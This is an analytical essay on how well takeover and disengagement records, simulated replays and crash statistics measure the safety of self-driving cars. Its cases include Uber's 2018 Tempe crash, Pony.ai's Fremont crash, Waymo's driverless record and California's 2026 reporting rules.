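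The state's form describes the takeover as a cautious act, but Krafcik wrote that the driver was reacting to what he thought was an imminent collision. If Waymo's simulation was right, both descriptions could be true, since the driver expected a crash that was not coming. Anyone sorting takeovers by their written descriptions could therefore class this one as either a precaution or a reaction to an imminent crash.

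TechHQ's *Human crashes robot-driven car* objected that Krafcik's claim depended on a simulation and that Waymo had released no data about the incident. The objection is fair, although the claim is plausible. The minivan was moving slowly, and braking would have given the merging car more room. The motorcyclist had already left the minivan's lane and was traveling faster, so would probably have passed. But the outcome depended on how far the other car would have come into the lane, and Waymo did not publish the predicted distances between the vehicles. The company also had an obvious interest in concluding that its software would have done better than its employee.

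Someone who accepts Waymo's replays as evidence that test drivers prevented crashes in Arizona should give similar weight to a replay showing that a driver caused one in Mountain View. The effect of a takeover is the chance of a crash without it minus the chance with it. In the plastic-bag example, 100 takeovers avert about 20 rear-end crashes. If each takeover also had a 2 percent chance of causing a different crash, the net benefit would be about 18 fewer crashes.

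The risk from the driver's own hurried maneuver is easy to overlook, because most such maneuvers end without a collision. To find the ones that avoided a collision only by luck, engineers would have to simulate variations of the driver's maneuver as well as the software's, for example by adding a motorcycle to the lane the driver entered.

Waymo marked the Mountain View collision on the state's form as occurring in conventional mode, meaning that a person was driving. That was accurate at the moment of impact. But a count of crashes in automated mode would omit the collision, and so would a count of simulated contacts, because the replay predicted no contact.

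## What about the failures that drivers did not catch?

A failure entered California's disengagement reports only if somebody, or the system itself, switched automated mode off. If a test car ran a stop sign at an empty intersection while its driver was looking elsewhere, automated mode stayed on and the company had no disengagement to report. If the car hit someone, the company filed a separate collision report. The disengagement reports therefore include errors that drivers caught or tried to catch, but omit most of those they missed.

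| | No crash | Crash |
|---|---|---|
| Driver corrected the error in time | Disengagement report, if the company judged the takeover necessary | Both reports, for example if the driver's maneuver led to a different collision |
| Driver did not correct the error in time | Usually no report | Collision report, plus a disengagement report if the driver took over before impact |

Most missed failures probably end without a crash, so nobody outside the company hears of them. If a driver misses ten errors, each with a one-in-ten chance of causing a crash, there is a 35 percent chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that none causes one. The public record would then look the same as if the driver had missed nothing.

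### Missed failures in the collision reports

Collision reports can include failures that drivers missed, but most of the crashes in them do not seem to involve one. Song and colleagues studied 168 California crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself until the collision or until a disengagement before it. About three quarters of the crashes, roughly 128, included no disengagement. However, 62 percent of the 168 crashes were rear-end collisions, and in 41 percent the test car had stopped. In crashes like these, the test driver often has no error to correct, so a crash without a disengagement is not necessarily a missed failure.

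The other 24 percent included a disengagement, and 68 percent of the time the collision was the next event. Some of these drivers presumably reacted too late. Others may have caused the crash by taking over, and in some cases the system may have handed back control too late for the driver to respond. The percentages do not show which of these happened.

Uber's crash record before March 2018 follows the same pattern. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by a federal accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents over about 18 months that involved Uber's test cars in automated mode. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and passing pedestrians vandalized stopped cars in two more. In one other case, a driver took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle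 and hit a parked car.

In the last case, an Uber car hit a bent post that stuck out of a bicycle lane into its path. This looks like a failure the driver missed. It was hard to tell from one such crash in 18 months how closely Uber's drivers were watching the road.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and footage from a camera facing the driver.

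| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Test driver |
|---:|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the system expects to stay still | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | |
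| 1.2 | Detects a bicycle directly in its path, recognizes an emergency and holds off braking for one second | |
| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer, which switches the system off |

The car was traveling at 39 mph when it hit her. The driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system detected the woman in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it did not recognize that she was crossing the road. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently tracked that person as a pedestrian. Uber trained its drivers to watch for people crossing this way, so it knew that they did.

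Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently, and it relied on the driver to handle real emergencies. The system did not alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, it braked firmly only if it could avoid the collision completely without slowing by more than 7 meters per second every second. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. According to police tests, the car could have slowed by about 9 meters per second every second on that road.

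The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes were not designed to handle conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British organization, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided it or slowed significantly before hitting it.

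Uber had also removed a human safeguard. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and took notes on the car's behavior. Uber then gave that job to the test driver, who took the notes on a tablet. By March 2018, the driver was almost the only safeguard against a crash after a serious software error.

This driver was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the bottom of the console, where she had put the phone. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. That lapse caused no crash and would never have appeared in a disengagement report.

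The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and avoid hitting her, so a person could have caught this failure. In California, the driver's steering movement 0.02 seconds before impact might have counted as a disengagement, since safe operation required someone to take over. If so, it would have looked like any other driver takeover on the state's form.

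Uber could have used its camera recordings to find drivers who were not watching the road, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 drivers who had broken the company's phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked the Tempe driver's recordings. She had no disciplinary record, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

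Uber took more interest in the failures that drivers caught. After each takeover, the driver could choose between two icons on the tablet, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for odd but harmless behavior by the car. This gave Uber a rough way to separate dangerous takeovers from the rest, although it described large numbers of them identically in its California filings.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of drivers, and its failure to address people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works.

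Uber stopped testing the next day. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on, and Uber had removed the one-second delay. The software kept an object's earlier positions even if its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber also cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from ten hours per shift to four.

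When a driver looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. This mattered for finding missed failures because the system recorded lapses in attention whether or not the car made a mistake.

### Pony.ai's crash without a test driver

In Tempe, the automated system kept driving despite its error, and the driver did not notice. In Pony.ai's October 2021 crash in Fremont, California, a false alarm shut the system down less than 2.5 seconds before impact, and the car had no test driver to take over. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, said the car was operating in driverless mode. Pandaily's *Pony.ai to Issue Autonomous Driving Recall in U.S* (2022) calls it "completely unmanned", so it was probably empty.

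In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022), Pony.ai said it corrected the code on the evening of the crash and updated all three affected systems the next day. In November 2021, the California DMV suspended the company's permit for driverless testing, its first suspension of such a permit, according to Claims Journal (2021). Pony.ai could still test with a driver aboard.

A test driver might have prevented this crash, but not easily. Earlier on her final trip, the Tempe driver took three seconds to take control after an alert that the system was disengaging. That would have been too slow in Fremont, although her alert may have been an early warning that needed no urgent response. If a quicker driver had steered the Pony.ai car back into its lane, the state's form would have listed one more disengagement by the system.

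Even collision reports could leave it unclear what had failed. The Robot Report quotes Pony.ai's description for the DMV, in which the car touched the divider while changing lanes "in autonomous mode". Four months after the crash, the company said in its recall report that the system had already shut down. NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Pony.ai's crash reports were accurate and on time. According to Land Line's *NHTSA investigating autonomous truck tech company following crash* (2022), NHTSA received the first one 15 days after the crash, although the rules allowed one day. NHTSA did not specify which details might be inaccurate.

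### How reliably do people notice errors?

Google's test drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond to the car's alerts, according to the company's first filing. That is faster than the 1.13-second average braking reaction for car drivers that Song and colleagues cite from other research. But Google's average, like all of California's response times, leaves out errors that drivers had to notice without an alert.

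An average can also hide a few dangerously slow responses. If 99 drivers respond in 0.8 seconds and one takes 5 seconds, the average is only 0.84 seconds. Even a fast response can't prevent a crash if the alert comes too late. In Tempe, the system sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact, so a driver who took 0.84 seconds to respond would have done so about 0.64 seconds after the car hit the woman.

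Researchers have studied for decades how well people monitor automation. The NTSB cites work on simulated industrial control, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship, and concludes that people are very poor at it. They tend to trust a system that usually works and stop checking it closely, which researchers call automation complacency. People also detect a smaller share of failures when failures are rare, so supervisors can become less effective as a system becomes more reliable.

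The NTSB does not give detection rates from these studies, and watching a control panel differs from sitting behind the wheel of a moving car. The research is therefore a good reason to expect that test drivers miss some failures, but it does not show how many.

A made-up example shows how complacency could distort disengagement figures. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver catches 99 percent of them, missing one per 100,000 miles. Engineers then improve the software so that it makes such an error only every 10,000 miles, but the driver has become less attentive and catches only 90 percent. The driver still misses one error per 100,000 miles, so the public is no safer. Yet if the company reports every catch and nothing else, its miles per disengagement rise from about 1,010 to 11,111.

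Real test drivers may do better or worse than this. Schwall and colleagues say that Waymo's drivers follow strict rules about phones and are continually monitored for drowsiness. These precautions should help, but Uber also had a strict phone rule and fired people for breaking it. How well drivers do depends largely on whether the company checks that they are paying attention during ordinary shifts, before anyone reports a problem.

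More recent crashes could provide better evidence, because since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. According to the California State Assembly paper, companies reported 927 crashes in the 12 months before June 2026. Since 2021, they had reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. These totals include both driverless cars and cars with a test driver, so they do not show how many crashes a person aboard failed to prevent.

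Some companies' reports may also be late. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, NHTSA wrote that it had identified numerous crash reports submitted several months or more after the crashes. The reporting order also covers driver-assistance products, so the delays may not involve Tesla's robotaxi service, which began in 2025 with safety monitors aboard. But anyone counting that service's crashes would need to know that the reports were complete.

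### Why a catch rate of 59 percent is misleading

A catch rate is the share of failures that the driver corrects in time. Waymo's Arizona data seem to provide the numbers for one. The replays predicted 27 contacts that drivers had averted. The cars also had 20 actual contacts, one of them in driverless operation, which leaves 19 with a driver aboard:

27 ÷ (27 + 19) = 59 percent

Most of the 19 actual contacts were not failures by the car, so they are weak evidence that Waymo's drivers missed about four in ten dangerous failures. In at least 13, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car. One of those vehicles was going 57 mph in a 35 mph zone, while the Waymo car was traveling at the speed limit.

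Four other contacts also had little to do with a missed software error. A pedestrian or cyclist bumped into a stationary Waymo car, a vehicle backed into another Waymo car at less than 3 mph, and a motorist moved into the lane of a third. In the most serious of the four, a motorist ran a red light at 36 mph. The remaining two of the 19 contacts happened after the test driver had taken over.

Leaving out the 13 rear-end collisions raises the catch rate to 82 percent (27 out of 33). Counting only the two contacts that followed a takeover as misses raises it to 93 percent (27 out of 29). The drivers' actions are the same in all three calculations, so the rates differ only because of which contacts someone decides the drivers could have prevented.

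In some of the 27 averted contacts, the driver was making up for another road user's mistake, so 27 is not an exact count of caught failures either. The 59 percent figure therefore compares a mix of dangers that drivers averted with a different mix that they often could not have averted.

None of these percentages includes errors that drivers missed but that led to no contact. Leaving them out is reasonable when estimating the share of would-be crashes that drivers prevented, because these errors did not lead to crashes. But a measure of how well drivers notice errors has to include them, as well as the harmless errors that drivers corrected, which Waymo's 27 averted contacts leave out.

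### What a proper catch rate needs

To calculate a proper catch rate, a company needs a list of its cars' errors that does not depend on a driver having noticed them. It could search complete recordings for times when a car ran a red light, braked late or passed too close to a vehicle or person. For each error, it would have to establish whether the driver took over, when the driver last had a chance to do so, and where the driver was looking. It could then exclude events in which the driver had nothing to correct or no time to act.

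The NTSB did most of this for the single failure in Tempe. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when an attentive driver would have had a good view of the woman. Full braking at any point in the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car before it reached her. Uber had routinely recorded the car's movements and the driver's gaze, so it could have made similar calculations for failures that hurt nobody.

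Software that fails to recognize a pedestrian on the road may fail again when the company uses it to search recordings for errors. Newer software or human reviewers can find some of what the original system missed. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software, the system correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before impact.

A company can also cause errors itself, so that it knows how many there were. Song and colleagues note that some of California's early disengagements came from planned fault injection, in which engineers introduce a fault. Engineers could make the car brake late for a dummy or drift out of its lane on a closed course, and count how often the driver corrected it in time. Drivers who expect a fault will probably watch more closely than they do late in an uneventful shift, so the test would tend to overstate the catch rate. Comparing where drivers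 look during the test and on ordinary shifts would give some idea of how large the difference is.

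## Can takeover data predict how safe the car is without a driver?

Before a company removes its test drivers, it has to estimate how often the cars will crash without them. Takeover records can provide three easily confused rates: reported disengagements, simulated contacts, and the contacts expected with nobody at the wheel. The third is the useful one for driverless operation, and it includes both the contacts that happened despite the driver and those the driver averted.

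Google's first report and Waymo's Arizona results contain enough information to calculate most of these rates. Waymo did not publish a California-style count of disengagements for Arizona, so the table uses its California figures from about the same time, taken from *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021).

| Driving | Event | Count | Miles | Miles per event | 95% interval |
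|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Google, California, 2014–15 | Reported disengagement | 341 | 424,331 | 1,244 | 1,100–1,400 |
| Google, California, 2014–15 | Simulated contact | 13 | 424,331 | 33,000 | 19,000–61,000 |
| Waymo, California, 2017–19 | Reported disengagement | 224 | 2.71 million | 12,100 | 10,600–13,900 |
| Waymo, Arizona, 2019 | Simulated contact that the driver averted | 27 | 6.1 million | 226,000 | 155,000–343,000 |
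| Waymo, Arizona, 2019 | Any contact expected without a driver | 46 | 6.1 million | 133,000 | 99,000–181,000 |

The 46 contacts in the last row combine the 27 that test drivers averted with the 19 that happened with a driver aboard. If the California and Arizona figures can be combined, treating every reported disengagement as a crash would overestimate Waymo's contact rate about elevenfold. Counting only the averted contacts would underestimate it by 41 percent.

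The intervals show how far the measured rates could be from the true rates by chance. They use the Poisson distribution, which describes how a count of rare, independent events varies when their rate is constant. Google's cars had 13 simulated contacts in 424,331 miles. The chance of 13 or fewer would be 2.5 percent if the true average over that distance were 22.2, and the chance of 13 or more would be 2.5 percent if it were 6.9. Dividing the miles by these averages gives the ends of the interval, 19,000 and 61,000 miles per contact. The interval does not cover errors in the simulator, which may be larger.

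Google's rate of simulated contacts fell between 2014 and 2015. Its cars had eight in about 53,000 miles in 2014, or one every 6,600 miles (confidence interval 3,400 to 15,300). In 2015 they had five in about 370,000 miles, or one every 74,000 (interval 32,000 to 228,000). The intervals do not overlap, so the overall figure of one every 33,000 miles describes neither year well. A forecast for 2016 would have had to start from the five contacts in 2015, and even if the cars did not change further, the true rate could have been anywhere within a sevenfold range.

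### The gap and the zero

Google's statement that its cars had driven 230,000 miles in 2015 without a simulated contact seems to offer a better forecast. When a car has no events over a distance fixed in advance, statisticians can set an upper limit on its rate of three events per that distance, because at that rate there is only a 5 percent chance of seeing none. A clean run of 230,000 miles would therefore suggest, with 95 percent confidence, no more than one contact every 77,000 miles.

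But Google chose this stretch after the fact, and it was a gap between two simulated contacts. The rate for all of 2015 was one contact every 74,000 miles, which is worse than the supposed limit. The calculation fails because almost any record contains a long gap somewhere. If five contacts fall at random over 370,000 miles, a particular 230,000-mile stretch has a 0.8 percent chance of containing none, but the chance of an empty stretch that long somewhere in the year is nearly 5 percent.

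Waymo expected none of the actual or simulated contacts from its 2019 driving in Arizona to cause serious injuries. Dividing the 6.1 million miles driven by three gives, with 95 percent confidence, a rate of no more than one severe contact every 2 million miles. This limit is weak, but it is valid because Waymo had chosen a full calendar year to even out seasonal effects, so the distance did not depend on when a severe contact happened.

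With human drivers, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or one every 92 million. A car that killed people ten times as often would still have had about an even chance of driving 6.1 million miles without a death. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that their mileage is too low to support meaningful conclusions about severe crashes. They say it is enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor crashes, and that the angles and directions of minor collisions may give some indication of the risk of worse ones.

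### How many miles would be enough?

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as people. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, set out the method and compare it with their own. For 95 percent confidence that a car causes deaths no more often than human drivers, it needs this many miles without a death:

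3.0 ÷ (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles) = 275 million miles

Showing that a car is 20 percent better than human drivers requires about 5 billion miles of driving, during which some deaths are likely.

This calculation does not use takeovers. It counts actual deaths and assumes a constant rate. A company cannot simply add miles driven with a test driver aboard, because the driver may have prevented a death that the car would have caused. To use those miles, the company would also have to count the fatal crashes it found in its simulated replays, and so would depend on the simulator for the rarest and most violent events.

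People turned to disengagements because measuring crash rates directly takes so many miles. According to *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), they were used mainly because they were supposed to capture a more frequent event, "almost an accident". Forecasts based on disengagements need far fewer miles, but they help only if disengagements rise and fall with the crashes that would happen without a driver.

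Hong and colleagues assume that the disengagement rate can serve as a proxy for the reliability of the automated system, partly because it can be hard to determine who was responsible for a collision. They studied four companies from December 2017 to November 2019, after California began publishing the exact date of each disengagement. Waymo had the lowest rate, at 0.083 disengagements per 1,000 miles, followed by Cruise at 0.120, Pony.ai at 0.225 and Zoox at 0.593.

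Their models let the rate change as engineers improve the software. The expected number of disengagements for a car on a given day is its mileage that day multiplied by a rate that all the company's cars share. One of the formulas they use, the Musa-Okumoto model, comes from research on software faults and has a simple form:

rate after *t* days = starting rate ÷ (1 + *b* × *t*)

The number *b* sets how quickly the rate falls. If a company starts at 0.2 disengagements per 1,000 miles and reaches 0.1 after a year, the model predicts 0.067 after two years and 0.05 after three. Improvement slows over time, as it would if engineers fixed the most common faults first. Hong and colleagues also fit a flexible curve to check whether such formulas miss a pattern in the data. They then test whether some cars in a fleet have persistently higher rates than others.

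These methods are sound for describing a trend in disengagements, but they cannot separate the effects of the software, the routes and the company's reporting threshold. For example, any such model fitted to Apple's data from before and after it changed its threshold in 2018 would have shown a very large gain in reliability.

Forecasting crashes would also require a stable number of disengagements per crash. Google reported about 26 disengagements for each simulated contact, and Waymo's figures from California and Arizona imply about 19. These numbers may be close only by coincidence, since they come from different software, places and rules for what to replay in simulation.

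Zhao and colleagues reject using disengagement trends to make safety claims. The conference paper they extended, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), used software reliability models to predict future disengagements. They still consider such predictions valuable for planning a test program. For example, a company could use them to decide how many test drivers it will need next year, and would lose little if the forecast were wrong.

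### Starting from a belief about the car

Zhao and colleagues' own method, conservative Bayesian inference, counts deaths or crashes on the road but also lets assessors use what they knew beforehand, which might come from simulation or from checks of a simple backup system that can stop the car. Assessors only have to state a few beliefs that they can defend, and the method fills in the rest in the most pessimistic way.

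Suppose assessors are 90 percent confident, before any road testing, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. A pessimistic assumption for the other 10 percent is that the car is only slightly worse than a human driver, because such a car is the hardest to expose by driving it. The odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Each mile without a death raises the odds slightly, and they reach 19 to 1 after 69 million such miles, a quarter of what Kalra and Paddock's method requires.

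If the assessors begin with only 10 percent confidence, they need 476 million miles. Deaths during the test also greatly increase the mileage needed. In an example with 43 deaths, even assessors who begin with 90 percent confidence need 79 billion miles to show that the car is 20 percent better than human drivers, compared with RAND's 5 billion.

Most of the reduction in required test miles therefore comes from the initial belief, which takeover data can support only a little. A car 100 times safer than human drivers would cause one death every 9.2 billion miles, but Waymo's 2019 replays could rule out only severe contacts more frequent than one every 2 million miles. An assessor who was 90 percent confident that a car met that level of safety would need very strong evidence from other sources.

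The method also applies when the car or the city changes. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, and the company wants the same 95 percent confidence about a second city. If assessors are certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no further testing. If they are 99 percent sure, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death. If they are 80 percent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than it needed in the first city, because the assessors began there with a strong belief that the car was far safer than people and now have only a weaker belief that it will do no worse than before.

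The same numbers apply to a new software version. *Certified Control* (2021) goes further and argues that any code change invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier driving. That is too strict if engineers can show that a change is minor, but 19 million miles for one percentage point of doubt is still a lot of driving for a company that updates its software often.

### Do near misses predict crashes?

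Near misses are much more common than crashes, so a reliable way to estimate crash rates from near misses would greatly reduce the miles needed. Researchers have tried to do this with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates how often events more extreme than any in the data will happen. Engineers can use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. For driving, researchers measure how close each encounter came to a collision, fit a curve to the closest ones and extend it to the point where the vehicles touch.

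*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes two recent studies by Anis and colleagues. The first used time to collision, calculated from self-driving cars' sensor data, to estimate crash risk on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The second extended the method to whole road corridors and added near misses with fixed objects. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) discusses proposals to estimate the collision rate of automated driving systems in a similar way.

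This method is weaker when a test driver is aboard, because the driver interrupts the encounters that look most dangerous. The recordings therefore contain too few of the very close encounters that determine the shape of the curve. Engineers could instead measure the distances in replays, where nobody intervenes, but Waymo's published Arizona results leave out near misses.

*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) concludes that near-miss measures are reliable for ranking encounters by severity but not for calculating absolute risk. Many encounters with less than 1.5 seconds to collision end safely, and researchers disagree on what value indicates real danger. The relationship between near misses and crashes also varies with the setting and the threshold a study uses. The paper adds that extreme value theory depends on strong, hard-to-verify assumptions about the shape of the curve beyond the data.

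*InterScenes* (November 2026), which describes a collection of driving recordings, compares ordinary encounters between a self-driving car and another road user with encounters in which the safety driver took over. The takeovers typically happened in tighter situations. The median shortest time to collision was 0.97 seconds in the takeovers, compared with 2.99 seconds in the ordinary encounters, and the median closest distance was 1.4 meters, compared with 2.4 meters.

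Some drivers in those recordings intervened before any measure of risk had become critical. One driver took over while there was still plenty of room, and explained in an interview that they had based the decision on how the encounter was likely to develop. Such a takeover would count as harmless in a tally based on time to collision, even if the driver was right about how the encounter would develop.

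*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) screened 5,781 takeovers in everyday driving for signs of danger. Braking exceeded 5 m/s² within three seconds of the takeover in 85 cases (1.5 percent). Time to collision fell below two seconds in 142 (3.9 percent) of the 3,662 takeovers for which it was available. These measurements begin when the driver takes over, so an early takeover that prevented a crash can look as uneventful as an unnecessary one.

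Both studies compare takeovers with other signs of danger, not with crashes. To test whether takeovers predict crashes, researchers would need records of one system's takeovers and of its later crashes without a driver. Waymo's published figures come closest to providing both.

### What happened without the drivers

The 2019 data from Arizona imply 7.5 contacts per million miles without a driver, with an interval of 5.5 to 10.1. At that rate, Waymo's first 65,000 driverless miles in Arizona would have produced about half a contact, and they produced one. That distance was far too short to test the prediction, because a single contact is compatible with any rate from one every 12,000 miles to one every 2.6 million.

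A better comparison came when the company reached one million driverless miles. In *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*, Victor, Kusano and colleagues count 20 contacts over that distance, with an interval of 12 to 31. That rate is more than two and a half times the one implied by the Arizona data, and the intervals do not overlap.

The prediction may have been better than it looks. The million miles included parts of California as well as Arizona, and eight of the 20 contacts were related to parking. Without those, 12 contacts remain, with an interval of 6 to 21 that does overlap with the prediction. But the Arizona count may have included some parking contacts too, so removing them from only one count could make the agreement look better than it is. Eleven of the 20 contacts happened while the Waymo car was stationary, and nine caused no damage.

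Nobody reported an injury in the first million miles, which was encouraging but could have been luck. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) used a human rate of 2.80 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had a 6 percent chance of the same result.

Kusano and colleagues examined 7.14 million driverless miles up to October 2023. They found 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, 80 percent below the human rate, but the finding was based on only about four crashes. They left out every crash with a test driver aboard because it was hard to separate the automated system's contribution from the driver's.

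By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. Waymo publishes safety data comparing the cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
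| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been involved in far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The comparison depends on some adjustments. Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day.

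Waymo's record does not yet show how its cars compare with human drivers on deaths. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumes that no one is killed over that distance and that the system's risk stays constant. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes, and it groups them with serious-injury crashes.

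Crashes with airbag deployment allow the closest comparison between the 2019 replays and the driverless record, because both count deployment in any vehicle. In 2019, with a test driver aboard, Waymo had two such crashes and predicted five more from the replays, for a combined rate of 1.1 per million miles (interval 0.5 to 2.4). Its later driverless rate in Phoenix was 0.30 per million miles. The Arizona data thus overestimated airbag crashes in the later driverless years, although they had underestimated contacts of all kinds in the first million driverless miles.

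The replays also predicted crash types poorly. About half of the simulated contacts in 2019 were angled collisions, which typically happen at intersections. In the driverless record, Waymo's advantage over human drivers is largest at intersections. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles there, while human drivers would have had 404 over the same distance. At 56.7 million miles, intersection crashes between vehicles already showed the largest reduction of any type, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

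The actual contacts in 2019, most of them rear-end collisions, were a better guide to driverless crashes. Rear-end collisions now account for 88 of Waymo's roughly 180 driverless injury crashes, and their rate is only 48 percent lower than that of human drivers.

### Why this is not a clean test

Waymo's engineers used the 2019 takeovers to improve the software. If they corrected the errors that led to simulated collisions at intersections, the replays would have helped prevent the crashes they predicted. The simulator may instead have exaggerated the danger, and the published data are not enough to tell which happened. Waymo's crash rates also combine many software releases, and recent ones account for most of the miles. The releases are combined because calculating a separate rate for each would make the estimates less certain.

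The cities changed as well. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 reported Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026, over an estimated 116 million driverless miles. The estimated rates are 2.9 crashes per million miles in Phoenix, 7.0 in San Francisco, 7.2 in Los Angeles and 10.2 in Austin. The mileage for each city is a rough estimate based on its share of Waymo's total to date, so the true differences may be smaller. Even so, a rate from suburban Phoenix would have poorly predicted the rates in the other three cities.

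Differing definitions of a crash make the comparison harder still. The 2019 results include a pedestrian touching a stationary car, while the federal reports cover contacts that cause, or allegedly cause, damage or injury. Among Waymo's federally reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41 percent changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Human crash rates vary even more with the definition. Kusano and colleagues cite a rate of 10.5 crashes per million miles in San Francisco, based on police reports and an allowance for unreported crashes. They also cite a rate of 64.9 from a study that put recording equipment in cars used mostly for ride-hailing in the same city.

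The driverless record also reflects a selection effect, since Waymo removed the test drivers only when it judged the software ready. The record therefore contains no releases that failed Waymo's checks. The low crash rate suggests that Waymo's decisions were good, but it does not show how much the simulated contacts contributed to them, because those contacts were only part of the evidence.

A clean test would use one software release in one city. Waymo would publish the contact rate it expected from test drives and replays, remove the drivers, and then count contacts the same way. At 7.5 contacts per million miles, about 13 million miles would yield 100 contacts, enough to measure the rate to within about 20 percent. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so the whole fleet could cover that distance within weeks, but the cars in a single city would take longer. Crashes with airbag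 deployment are rarer, at 0.29 per million miles, so measuring their rate as precisely would take about 345 million miles, more than all of Waymo's driverless driving up to June 2026.

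## What does California collect now, and would it record a driver's catch?

On April 28, 2026, California stopped requiring disengagement reports. Companies testing self-driving cars now have to report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation of the system. This clearly covers a broken sensor, but it may not cover a dangerous decision by a car that is working as built, which is one of the main things test drivers are there to catch.

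The system failure report is one of five that the California DMV requires during testing. The DMV's press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), calls system failures, immobilizations and hard braking "new safety metrics".

| Report | What the company reports | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Takeovers in response to a malfunction or degradation | Testing with a driver, monthly |
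| Hard braking | Sharp braking by the automated system on roads with limits of 35 mph or more | All testing, monthly |
| Immobilizations | Driverless cars that stop and need a person to get them moving | Driverless testing, monthly |
| Miles | Each car's miles in automated mode, with and without a driver | All testing, monthly |
| Crashes | The same reports that companies send to NHTSA | All testing, by the federal deadlines |

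The California DMV defines a system failure as a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that keeps the system from reliably performing its part of the dynamic driving task "on a sustained basis". The dynamic driving task is the regulation's term for the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road. The definition of system failure includes situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited".

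Companies must report these takeovers whatever their simulations predict, so they can no longer leave one out because a replay ended harmlessly.

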